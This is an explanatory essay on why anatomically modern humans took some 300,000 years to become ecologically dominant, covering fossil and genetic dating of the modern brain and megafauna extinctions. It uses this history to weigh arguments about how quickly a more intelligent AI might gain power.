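# The long delay between anatomically modern humans and human ecological dominance

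## What is the delay, and why does it matter for arguments about intelligence?

Anatomically modern humans, meaning people whose skeletons fall within or close to the range of people living today, have existed for about 300,000 years. For nearly all of that time, they all lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, and humans are usually said to have become the planet's dominant species only with the start of one or the other. The delay is the time between the first anatomically modern humans and that dominance.

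Archaeologists have puzzled over a closely related question since the 1990s. The delay also matters to writers on artificial intelligence. If people with brains like ours went hundreds of thousands of years without much power over the world, perhaps a machine that thinks better than we do would not gain much power quickly either. Whether that follows depends on how long the delay was and what caused it.

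### The timeline

The oldest fossils that palaeontologists usually class as *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old. Some groups left Africa early and were in what is now Israel more than 170,000 years ago, but those populations seem mostly to have died out. People outside Africa today descend mainly from a later spread, which began between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) dates the first settled villages to around 11,000 years ago, in western Asia, with farming and herding soon after. Many accounts date the start of farming slightly earlier, and 12,000 years ago is the usual round figure. Cities appeared in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, and writing followed within a few centuries.

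| Event | Years ago, rounded | Share of the species' history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 0% |
| Main spread out of Africa | 60,000 | 80% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| First cities | 6,000 | 98% |
| First writing | 5,000 | 98% |
| Industry | 250 | 99.9% |

So 288,000 of the 300,000 years, or 96 percent, passed before anyone farmed. Counting instead from the younger Omo Kibish fossils in Ethiopia, which are about 233,000 years old, only lowers the figure to 95 percent.

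These dates mark the earliest case of each development anywhere. Farming began separately in China, Central America and West Africa, while people in Australia went on hunting and gathering. The percentages are shares of time. Because populations were tiny for most of the period, far fewer than 96 percent of all human lives came before farming.

### Renfrew's sapient paradox

Renfrew raised the archaeologists' version of the puzzle, which he called the "sapient paradox", in 1996. In the abstract of a 2013 talk for CARTA, a research centre on human origins, he asked, "So what took so long?" (*Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, 2013). Renfrew (2001), in *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies*, compares humans to computers. The "hardware", the human body and brain, took its present form early, but the behaviour that most sets humans apart from other mammals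 came tens of thousands of years later. He imagines an observer from another planet visiting Europe in the late ice age. Apart from the cave paintings of France and Spain, he thinks, little there would hold the visitor's attention, whereas the pyramids, the Mesopotamian temple towers and the cities of the Indus would. Specialists in the period told him he was exaggerating, and he concedes they had a point, since they could list new stone blades, bone tools, beads, burials and flint carried over long distances. Renfrew still concluded that the presence of our species is necessary for complex behaviour but not sufficient.

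Renfrew bases his claim that the hardware was ready on language. People in every part of the world can learn to speak, and the ancestors of the people now outside Africa scattered in different directions from about 60,000 years ago. It would be very odd if each group had then evolved the same capacity separately, so the capacity must be older than the scattering. He infers that a child born today differs very little in innate ability from one born 60,000 years ago.

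This is a good argument, but it supports a shorter delay than the one people usually quote. It shows that minds like ours existed by 60,000 years ago, which leaves 48,000 years until farming. A delay of 288,000 years requires evidence about much older brains. In 2001 Renfrew placed the origin of the species more than 100,000 years ago, and by 2006 he placed it about 200,000 years ago. New dates for Jebel Irhoud, published in 2017, then moved it to around 300,000 years ago. These earlier origin dates roughly tripled the delay without any new findings about farming.

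The other end of the gap is also open to dispute. In *The sapient paradox*, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) asks why the period of rapid change should start with villages rather than with the first boats or the first painted caves. With either of those earlier starting points, the run-up to the modern world looks much more gradual. Donald still accepts Renfrew's central observation that cultural and technological change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago and that no known change in the brain explains it.

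Renfrew's question concerns complex behaviour, such as monuments, writing, weights and measures, property and money. The question for arguments about AI concerns power, which doesn't always accompany complex behaviour. Painting a cave is very complex behaviour, but it has no effect on the surrounding animals, while people with no cities or writing can do a great deal of damage. Tattersall (2019), in *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, describes modern humans leaving Africa around 70,000 years ago and driving every other kind of human in the Old World to extinction by about 40,000 years ago, long before the first known temples.

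The useful measure of power is ecological dominance, meaning that one species affects other species and the land more than any other species does. Dominance can be measured in several ways, including by a species' range, its numbers, its biomass (the combined weight of all its living members), the extinctions it causes and the energy it uses. These measures give different dates for human dominance. Humans look unremarkable in their energy use until very recently, but they had already reached Australia while still living entirely by hunting and gathering.

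### The chimpanzee comparison

The delay matters to people who write about AI because it is the standard objection to a common argument that advanced AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) sets out this argument in order to reject it. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and a human brain is only roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. If such a modest difference in brains produced such a vast difference in power, a similar step from humans to machines might do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superhuman AI, drew this comparison in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. The delay counts against the argument because humans had large brains long before they had this much power.

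The two sides disagree about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra power to change the world comes from a given increase in thinking ability. People who expect steep returns think that a modest increase in intelligence can bring a very large increase in power. The chimpanzee comparison is probably their most vivid evidence, though it is only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, looks for other cases and finds none. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them. If intelligence reliably turned into power, one would expect the cleverest animal in each forest to dominate it. The post concludes that something more like a dividing line separates humans from other animals, and that nobody knows whether there is another such line above us.

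The usual candidate for that line is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools and learn some of their habits from each other, but they do not improve on their grandparents' tools the way humans do. One commenter under the LessWrong post reports having a physics degree but no idea how to make bronze. The commenter adds that most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but few would ever have thought of them.

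Vinding argues that the great leap in human power came from cumulative culture. On his account, it happened between early humans and present-day ones, whose brains are about the same, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans, whose brains differ. Early humans could presumably have learned physics if anyone had been around to teach it. If he is right, it is a mistake to make the familiar comparison between a modern human and a chimpanzee and attribute the whole difference to the brain, because the human has also inherited techniques built up over a very long time, while the chimpanzee has inherited almost none.

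### The objection, step by step

Laid out in full, the objection from the delay goes like this:

1. Human brains were modern by about 300,000 years ago.
2. Humans became ecologically dominant only with farming, about 12,000 years ago, or with industry, about 250 years ago.
3. So for most of the species' existence, humans had their intelligence and did not have dominance.
4. So intelligence alone does not bring power quickly.

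The first two steps are factual claims, and both are uncertain. Skulls from around 300,000 years ago mix modern and archaic features, so it is unclear when the modern brain appeared. The date of dominance depends on the measure, and some measures put it well before farming. Step 3 subtracts one date from the other, so the result depends heavily on which dates are used. The delay is 20,000 years if the modern brain dates to 60,000 years ago and dominance began when the other human species disappeared 40,000 years ago. It is almost 300,000 years if measured from Jebel Irhoud to the steam engine.

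A few people think the evidence instead undermines the premise about brains. Another commenter under the LessWrong post asks why humans needed over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow if they are so inherently clever, and suggests that a scientist sent back in time might not have found early humans much brighter than other animals. That seems too strong. As someone replied there, anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding techniques that they had to learn from each other, and hunter-gatherer technology is much more sophisticated than it looks.

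Step 4 is an inference, and it can be wrong even if every date in the objection is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a group's power equals the cube of its members' intelligence, multiplied by how many of them there are and by how much they know. Returns to intelligence are then steep, since doubling intelligence multiplies power by eight. But a small band that knows very little still has very little power, and its descendants can become thousands of times more powerful by growing in number and learning more, without becoming any more intelligent. That world would also have a long delay much like ours. The delay therefore doesn't directly test the steep-returns view, which is about what happens when intelligence increases, because prehistory shows what happened when intelligence stayed about the same and other things changed.

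The objection defeats the cruder view that a clever enough mind gains power whatever its circumstances. How much more it establishes depends on what "alone" means, since early humans were short of several things at once.

Early modern humans were few in number. A good idea is less likely to occur to anyone, or to reach other people before its inventor dies, when there are few people and groups seldom meet. If this was the main obstacle to human dominance, the delay is evidence about small, scattered populations of intelligent beings. It would be weak evidence about a mind that can run as many copies of itself as the available computers can hold.

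Vinding favours the explanation that early modern humans had too little accumulated knowledge. A person born 100,000 years ago had a modern or nearly modern brain but no written knowledge to learn from. On this view, the delay shows how little an intelligent mind can do without inherited knowledge. It is less obviously relevant to an AI that starts with what humans have already written. As one LessWrong commenter points out, language models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

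Alternatively, the delay may have been long because some advances cannot happen until others have, however many people are working on them and however clever they are. Renfrew's own examples fit this explanation. The skills of the smith probably grew out of those of the potter, who had already learned to control a hot fire. Coins, which appeared around the Aegean in the sixth century BC, required metalworking and a community that had agreed to treat precious metal as valuable. Cities everywhere needed farming or herds. If the delay came mostly from having to complete many such steps in order, it should count against a very fast rise in the power of AI more than the other explanations do, because copying a mind or giving it a library doesn't remove the need to try things out in the world.

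"Quickly" is also relative. A delay of 288,000 years is very long compared with a human life but short compared with the evolution of a species. Renfrew asked what took so long, but he also wanted to know how our species could transform its whole way of life within ten or twenty thousand years, when the behaviour of other animals changes little in hundreds of thousands.

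## When did human brains become modern?

The usual starting date for the delay, 300,000 years ago, comes from skulls with modern-looking faces. It is much harder to tell whether the brains were modern too. Brains rot, so researchers have to study the insides of old skulls, the DNA of living people and, for more recent periods, DNA from ancient bones.

### The oldest skulls

In 1961 an almost complete skull turned up by accident at a mine at Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco. Researchers at first took it for a kind of African Neanderthal, about 40,000 years old. After new excavations, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) reported an age of 315,000 years, plus or minus 34,000, in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*. The date comes from thermoluminescence, which measures the time since a stone was last in a fire. The layer held the remains of at least five people, including a child of about seven.

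The Jebel Irhoud people had short faces tucked under the braincase, almost indistinguishable from faces today. Their teeth were large but modern in form. Their braincases, however, were long and low like those of older human species, rather than round like ours. Hublin and colleagues conclude that the modern face came early and that evolution over the last 300,000 years mainly altered the braincase. Because the braincase held the brain, this makes it harder to date the modern mind from these fossils.

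The oldest skull with a tall braincase and a chin is Omo I, from Omo Kibish in southern Ethiopia. For years its accepted age was about 197,000 years. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) revised this in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, using a thick bed of volcanic ash above the spot where the bones were found. The ash is too fine to date directly, so they matched the chemistry of its glass to an eruption of Shala, a volcano about 350 kilometres away. Crystals in the pumice there dated the eruption to 233,000 years ago, plus or minus 22,000. Omo I lay beneath the ash, so it must be older than the eruption, but nobody yet has a firm upper limit on its age.

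A second skull from Omo Kibish has a braincase that looks very different from that of Omo I. In Hublin and colleagues' shape analysis, it falls between two of the Jebel Irhoud skulls. Researchers still disagree about whether the two Omo people lived at the same time. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* describes the wider pattern as a mosaic, in which the small face, the chin and the round braincase did not appear together. Any line between "early" and "modern" members of the species is therefore partly a choice.

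### Size came early and shape came late

As a child's brain grows, it leaves its impression on the inside of the skull. A cast of that space, called an endocast, shows the brain's size and outline and some traces of its surface folds, but not its internal wiring.

Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz published the best-known endocast study of our species in 2018. They scanned skulls with X-rays, built the casts on a computer and marked hundreds of matching points on each one to compare shape separately from size. According to Science News' *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more*, the sample included 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils: three from the oldest period, four from about 120,000 to 115,000 years ago, and 13 from about 36,000 to 8,000 years ago. The team compared them with 89 present-day people, eight Neanderthals and ten members of other extinct human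 species.

Human brains reached modern size before they reached modern shape. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) reports that the Jebel Irhoud brains had a volume of around 1,400 millilitres, well within the range of people today. Brain shape changed gradually, and only the fossils younger than 35,000 years had brains as round as those of living people. The researchers concluded that the modern shape emerged between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

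That range mostly reflects a gap in the sample, which has no skulls from between the group of four and the group of 13. The rounding could have finished early or late in that gap. The sample also has only seven skulls from the species' first 200,000 years.

The finding about size is much more secure, but it gives the objection little support. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. If size is enough for a modern mind, they had modern minds too, and the puzzle is no longer particularly about our species. Otherwise, a brain volume of 1,400 millilitres at Jebel Irhoud can't show that the people there thought as we do.

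### Does a rounder skull mean a different brain?

Neubauer thinks the rounding probably mattered. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his account of the work, he points out that the parietal area and the cerebellum in particular bulged outwards. The parietal area, towards the top and back of the head, brings together information from different senses. The cerebellum, at the lower back, helps control movement and plays a part in language and social thinking. Babies are born with rather long brains, which become round within a few months, while much of the brain's wiring is forming. Neubauer suspects that evolution changed this early stage of growth. He accepts that a change in the shape of these regions doesn't necessarily mean their functions changed. He would like to drop the term "anatomically modern humans", since people apply it to fossils from 100,000 years ago whose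 braincases were not yet fully modern.

The rival explanation is that heads became rounder because faces shrank. Faces have become smaller over the past 200,000 years or more, and a big face and jaw can pull the base of the skull into a longer shape. Neubauer replies that the Jebel Irhoud people already had modern faces and large brains but not round heads. This doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because a face can have a modern shape and still be big.

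Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, using the fact that the brain nearly stops growing at around five or six, while the face keeps growing until adulthood. If early brains were built differently, the difference should already be visible in children. If the face is responsible, early children should look much like children today, and the difference should appear only as they grow up.

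Zollikofer and colleagues restored the skulls of a child and an adult from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and added 120,000- to 100,000-year-old fossils from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel. The adults' endocasts differed clearly from those of living adults. The children's fell at the edge of the range for living children, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Across the whole sample, which also included other human species, the size of the braincase relative to the face accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape. The researchers conclude that brains built like ours existed at least 160,000 years ago, and that the long adult skulls probably reflect how people chewed or breathed.

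The design is good, but the sample included only three fossil children, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh also stayed outside the modern range after the team corrected for face size. Since none of these fossils is older than 160,000 years, the result can't support the 300,000-year date.

Researchers have also studied whether roundness is related to thinking among people alive now. Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, used brain scans and DNA from 33,951 adults in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They scored each brain on a line running from the average Neanderthal shape to the average present-day one, then found 28 regions of the genome with variants linked to a higher or lower score. The genetics of roundness did not overlap significantly with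 those of general cognitive performance, but overlapped weakly with those of reading and language skills (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be complete overlap).

So having a slightly rounder head doesn't make a person cleverer. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the evolution of rounder heads greatly improved human thinking. Everyone in the database already has a round head by fossil standards, and all of them have European ancestry. The genetic variants behind the small differences among them may not be the ones that changed the species.

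### The argument from shared ancestry

Comparing living populations may be a better way to date the modern brain than studying skulls. Renfrew reasoned that a capacity shared by every living population must be older than the spread out of Africa. But some populations within Africa separated much earlier than that, so the same reasoning gives an older date.

Geneticists broadly agree that the deepest split among living people is between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and the ancestors of everyone else. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) collected 15 studies, whose estimates of the split's date ranged from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Studies of whole genomes had a midpoint of about 135,000 years. DNA that passes only from father to son gave 138,000, and DNA that passes only from mother to child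 gave 110,000. Miyagawa and colleagues settled on 135,000, plus or minus 20,000. They argue that the capacity for language was in place by then, because the descendants on both sides of the split have language and the world's 7,000 or so languages are strikingly similar in how they work.

The middle of 15 disparate estimates gives only a rough date for the split. Two of the studies, one from 2016 and one from 2020, put it closer to 200,000 years ago, which would strengthen the argument by making the capacity older. The split also gives only the latest possible date for the capacity. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech too, which would push language back to a common ancestor about half a million years ago.

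*What is human language, when did it evolve* gives a good argument against the theory that a genetic change around 40,000 years ago, when art flourished in Europe, created the modern mind. People had already left Africa for other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a capacity that appeared so late could have reached everybody.

It would have been hard, but perhaps not impossible, for a useful gene variant that arose 80,000 years ago to spread between populations that had already split. Human groups have repeatedly interbred after long separations, so a split date does not mean that two populations never met again. Many living people carry fragments of Neanderthal DNA, even though their ancestors had split from the Neanderthals more than 500,000 years ago. Similar pressures could also have produced similar changes in different places, although this seems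 unlikely for anything as complicated as language.

Every living population has a round braincase, so by the argument from shared ancestry the trait should be at least 135,000 years old. Yet the fossils from 120,000 to 100,000 years ago don't have it. Either those people contributed little ancestry to anyone alive today, or the trait spread between populations or evolved in parallel after they split. If that could happen to the shape of the head, it could in principle happen to something in the brain. The argument is still good evidence that most of our mental abilities are more than 100,000 years old, but it doesn't exclude later improvements.

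### Genetic changes that affect the brain

Laboratory work has identified a few differences between our brain genes and those of Neanderthals. The protein made by one gene, TKTL1, differs from the Neanderthal version in a single building block. In 2022 researchers in Dresden reported that the modern version made the developing brains of mice and ferrets produce more of the cells that generate neurons. Small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish produced fewer of those cells when they had the Neanderthal version. In 2025 a team in New York reported that mice with the modern human version of NOVA1, a gene that helps control how nerve cells use other genes, made different calls from ordinary mice.

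Neither result shows that anyone became a better thinker, and neither does much to explain the delay. Almost everyone alive has the modern versions of both genes, so the changes probably happened before the ancestors of living people first split into separate populations. These changes may help explain why we differ from Neanderthals, but probably not why farming began 12,000 years ago rather than 100,000 years ago.

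Ancient DNA shows recent change more directly. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the last 10,000 years. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common over time in a way that migration and chance can't explain. They found many hundreds of variants under strong selection, far more than earlier work had suggested.

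They also looked at combinations of variants that predict traits in people today. The predicted values for some traits shifted by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth of the population. Predicted body fat and schizophrenia risk fell, and predicted cognitive performance rose. According to PsyPost, cognitive performance here meant intelligence test scores and years of schooling.

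Researchers worked out the predictions in modern industrial societies, and Akbari and colleagues warn that it is unclear how they relate to whatever was useful in the past. There were no schools in 8000 BC, so a variant that now goes with staying in education might have spread because it did something quite different for early farmers.

Selection during this period can't be the reason farming began, because the period starts after farming had begun in western Asia. The result also covers only one of the regions where farming began. If the scores meant the same thing in the past, which is far from certain, Renfrew would have to qualify his claim that a child born 60,000 years ago differed very little from one born today. The more natural reading is that farming changed the conditions of life, and genes changed in response.

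### How long was the delay?

The first step of the objection, that human brains were modern by about 300,000 years ago, is true of their size. The evidence supports a later date for when they became modern in other respects, probably between 160,000 and 135,000 years ago. The Herto child and the Khoisan split independently support this range, though neither is conclusive.

A very late date would shorten the delay and also fit the view that returns to intelligence are steep. If brains were still changing in some important way until 50,000 years ago, as Neubauer's team suspects they may have been, then a fairly small change in the brain came shortly before people spread across most of the world, as that view predicts. The objection depends on brains having stayed the same for a long time while human power did not grow, and the case for that weakens with each step down the table.

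| Starting point | Years ago | Years until farming |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size in today's range, modern face (Jebel Irhoud) | 300,000 | 288,000 |
| Tall braincase and chin (Omo I) | about 233,000 or more | about 221,000 or more |
| Child's endocast similar to today's (Herto) | 160,000 | 148,000 |
| Deepest split among living people | 135,000 | 123,000 |
| Main spread out of Africa | 60,000 | 48,000 |
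| Fully round braincase, at the latest | 35,000 | 23,000 |

Counting to the start of industry instead of the start of farming adds nearly 12,000 years to every row. That hardly changes the first row's figure but increases the last row's by half.

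## How powerful were humans before farming?

The second step of the objection is that humans became dominant only with farming or industry. Their geographic range, their place in the food chain and the extinctions of other species suggest that this happened long before farming, but their numbers, biomass and energy use point to a time long after farming began.

### Spreading across the world

A species' niche is the set of conditions in which it can live. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, tested whether the human niche in Africa changed over time. They collected 479 dated layers of human occupation, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, from African sites, and used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and plant cover at each place and time. They then compared two statistical models. In one,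 people always preferred the same conditions, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the other, their preferences could change.

Younger sites are much more common than older ones, partly because they survive better, so the team thinned out the younger ones to match. They ran the comparison 100 times, each time drawing new dates from within the margins of error, and the model with changing preferences was clearly better in 91 runs. From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of the forests of West and Central Africa and of the deserts in the north. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, and a second one began about 29,000 years ago.

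Hallett and colleagues do not credit any single invention for the wider human niche, and they warn that a wider niche doesn't have to mean more people. The evidence is thin in places, with only two data points from tropical rainforest, and the study does not cover the species' first 180,000 years.

The early groups that left Africa before this expansion went further than Israel. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* dates their presence in Europe to about 210,000 years ago and in China to 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. Only the later expansion was permanent. People reached Australia about 50,000 years ago, southern Europe by 46,000, North America by about 16,000 and South America by 14,600. Hunter-gatherers therefore lived on every continent except Antarctica well before anyone farmed.

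Before farming, humans lived on six continents, an extraordinary range for a large mammal. Wolves lived across Europe, Asia and North America but never reached Australia on their own. But range measures adaptability more than power. Brown rats now live on the same six continents and are not considered ecologically dominant.

### Hunting the largest animals

Humans' place in the food chain is a better measure of their power. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), a review, points out that many of the largest plant-eaters probably had no predators as adults. But humans hunted them, including mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found places where people killed large animals in Africa, Europe, Asia and both Americas, though not yet in Australia or New Guinea.

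Humans were top predators by 45,000 years ago at the latest. But the review also describes earlier human species as capable hunters of very large animals, so modern humans may have inherited their place at the top of the food chain. In that case, there was no delay by this measure, and no rise in power to attribute to the modern brain.

### The loss of the large mammals

Extinctions are the best evidence that people without farms could transform whole continents. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived in the late ice age. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial.

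*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) uses a lower threshold of 10 kilograms. It counts 177 species that disappeared, everywhere or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) counts genera (groups of closely related species) among mammals over 44 kilograms. The table combines the two counts.

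| Continent | Species lost (Sandom and colleagues) | Share of genera lost (Barnosky) | Main losses, years ago | Modern humans present, years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 26 (with nearby islands) | 88% | 60,000–40,000 | about 50,000 |
| South America | 62 | 83% | 12,000–8,000 | by 14,600 |
| North America | 43 | 72% | 13,500–11,500 | by about 16,000 |
| Europe and Asia | 19 and 38 | 35% | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 | southern Europe by 46,000 |
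| Africa | 18 | 21% | no clear cluster | from the start |

The species column adds up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent. The date of human arrival in Australia is uncertain, and Sandom and colleagues cite a range of 72,000 to 44,000 years ago. Some of the American losses came after farming began in western Asia, but the people hunting in the Americas then were not farmers.

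Large mammals suffered the heaviest losses where they had never encountered any human species. Sandom and colleagues sorted 229 countries and regions into three groups: sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved; the parts of Europe and Asia where older human species had lived; and places where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive. This grouping alone explained 64 percent of the variation in the share of species lost, while the best model using only climate change since the coldest part of the ice age explained 20 percent. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent of its large mammals, but Uruguay lost 78 percent. California lost 53 percent even though its climate had changed relatively little.

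The 64 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the explanation divides the world into only three parts. Other differences between Africa and Australia or the Americas could account for part of the figure. The analysis also compares places more than dates, so establishing the timing requires separate evidence.

Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, looked for such evidence in the DNA of 139 surviving species of large mammal. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. The two copies tend to have a more recent common ancestor in a smaller population, so they differ less. Comparing them stretch by stretch therefore gives a rough history of the breeding population's size.

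According to the team's overall model, animal populations shrank by only about 3 percent between 1 million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89 percent after that. The decline steepened at different times in different regions, between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The researchers also fitted a model of climate and population to the period before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later populations. Its predictions fit well until 75,000 years ago, then increasingly overestimated the number of animals. Of the 32 models they compared for the whole period, the best used only the dates of human arrival.

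This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on finding fossils. But a late decline is consistent with any influence that began late, and the method cannot detect short events. In the Americas, the decline began before the first known people arrived. Bergman and colleagues suggest that a cooling climate or an earlier human arrival could explain this. They also estimate that the number, total weight and energy use of wild large mammals have fallen by 92 to 95 percent. That estimate compares the distant past with today, so it includes the effects of farming and industry.

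Svenning is an author of all three of these studies, so they are not independent of each other.

### The case for climate

The main rival explanation is that a changing climate killed the animals. The last ice age brought sudden swings in temperature, and in North America the heaviest losses came around the same time as both the arrival of people and a sharp cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, found that the declines there correlated with changes in climate but not with growth in human numbers.

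Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, found that three of the North American cases they studied looked like the result of hunting, while five fitted climate change. They estimated past populations by adding up radiocarbon dates, since more people or more mammoths should leave more remains to date. Stewart and colleagues criticise that method because it confuses real changes in numbers with uncertainty about the dates. Both studies test for links between human numbers and animal declines, so they could easily miss a small, stable population of hunters that killed slightly too many animals every year.

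Svenning and colleagues reply to the climate case with several kinds of evidence:

- Earlier ice ages were about as severe and as unstable, but large mammals did not die out in this way. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only at the end of the last ice age.
- Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, and many could eat a wide range of plants.
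- Fungi that grow on dung leave spores in lake mud, and these show large animals declining in Australia about 41,000 years ago, when the climate there was not changing much.
- In the thousand years before mastodons died out, their tusks show them maturing at younger ages, which is not what one would expect of starving animals.

A purely climatic explanation has most difficulty accounting for why earlier ice ages didn't cause comparable extinctions. The spread of modern humans is the obvious candidate for what made the last one different, but climate may also have contributed. Prescott, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people*, found that models with both human arrival and climate fitted the extinctions best. Barnosky also blames a combination of the two. The evidence is clearer in Australia, where Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues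 (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, rule out climate as the cause. Most of these species would probably have survived if modern humans had stayed in Africa, although climate may have contributed substantially to the extinctions in North America and northern Eurasia.

Even a few hunters could have slowly emptied a continent of its very large animals, though critics doubt it. These animals breed slowly, so they can't easily replace even modest losses. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year loses more than 99 percent of its members in 500 years, and no hunter would live long enough to see most of that decline. Svenning and colleagues agree with critics that the original overkill theory was wrong to claim that people swept through North America and wiped out the animals almost at once. In South America, sites where people killed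 now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years.

This makes the human role more believable, but it also makes the extinctions weaker evidence of human power. The hunters probably didn't intend to exterminate anything, and they were destroying their own food supply. Some researchers think this loss later helped push people into farming. Causing an extinction doesn't require much intelligence either. Svenning and colleagues note that the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, disappeared from mainland Australia when people introduced the dingo.

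Modern humans may not have caused the damage alone. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (2018) found that large mammals were already dying out faster than small ones at the start of its 125,000-year record, before modern humans' main spread out of Africa. Svenning and colleagues discuss even earlier losses in Africa, which some researchers attribute to earlier human species and others to climate.

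Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, compares these losses with the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which killed about 75 percent of species of all kinds. The ice-age losses were almost entirely among large animals. That was still a remarkable effect for hunter-gatherers to have, and as far as anyone knows, no other single species was having a comparable effect.

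### Few people, and very little of them by weight

The other measures give a very different picture. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million, roughly the population of Los Angeles today. Such figures are rough, but nobody thinks there were hundreds of millions of people.

A population of four million was not unusual for a large mammal. Bergman and colleagues' main estimate is that about 1.1 billion large mammals of 457 species were alive at any one time before 100,000 years ago, an average of 2.4 million per species. Some species were far more numerous than humans. Bergman and colleagues cite estimates of about 30 million bison in North America before commercial hunting destroyed the herds, and 27 million African elephants before the height of the ivory trade.

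At 50 kilograms each, the roughly 4 million people alive when farming began weighed about 200,000 tonnes in total. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that wild land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Humans therefore weighed about 0.2 percent as much as wild land mammals at the start of farming.

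Those two totals also suggest that only a quarter of wild mammal biomass had been lost by then. Bergman and colleagues' figures imply a larger loss, since they estimate that now-extinct species once made up about 62 percent of the total weight of large mammals. By either estimate, humans had removed far more animal biomass than their own bodies added.

| Million tonnes | About 10,000 years ago | 1850 | Today |
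|---|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 90 | 50 | about 20 |
| Humans and domestic mammals | about 0.2 | 200 | about 1,050 |

The table uses Our World in Data's estimates, except for the 0.2. Today humans make up 36 percent of all mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals, including whales, 5 percent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) found that in the 1850s, wild mammals on land and at sea together still weighed about as much as humans and their animals, around 200 million tonnes each. On land alone, humans and their livestock already far outweighed wild mammals.

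When humans came to outweigh wild mammals depends on whether they are compared with all species together or with a single one. The Weizmann Institute reports that human biomass has risen by roughly 700 percent since 1850, so humans must have weighed about 50 million tonnes then, the same as all wild land mammals put together. Outweighing a single species is easier, but even that took a long time. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the American plains bison that multiply out to 32 million tonnes, the weight of 640 million people, which was about the world's population in 1700. If there were only 30 million bison, at half a tonne each, humans would have matched their weight about 1,000 years ago.

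Biomass alone is clearly an imperfect guide to power. Cattle make up 38 percent of mammal biomass and humans only 36 percent, yet humans are the dominant species. Livestock have to count as part of the human effect on the world.

Barnosky estimates that the total weight of large mammals, including people and livestock, crashed between about 15,500 and 11,500 years ago and took some 9,700 years to recover. It returned to its old level only around the start of the Industrial Revolution, then rose far above it. He infers that humans could take over the energy that other large animals had once used, but could not exceed that natural limit until they began to burn coal and oil.

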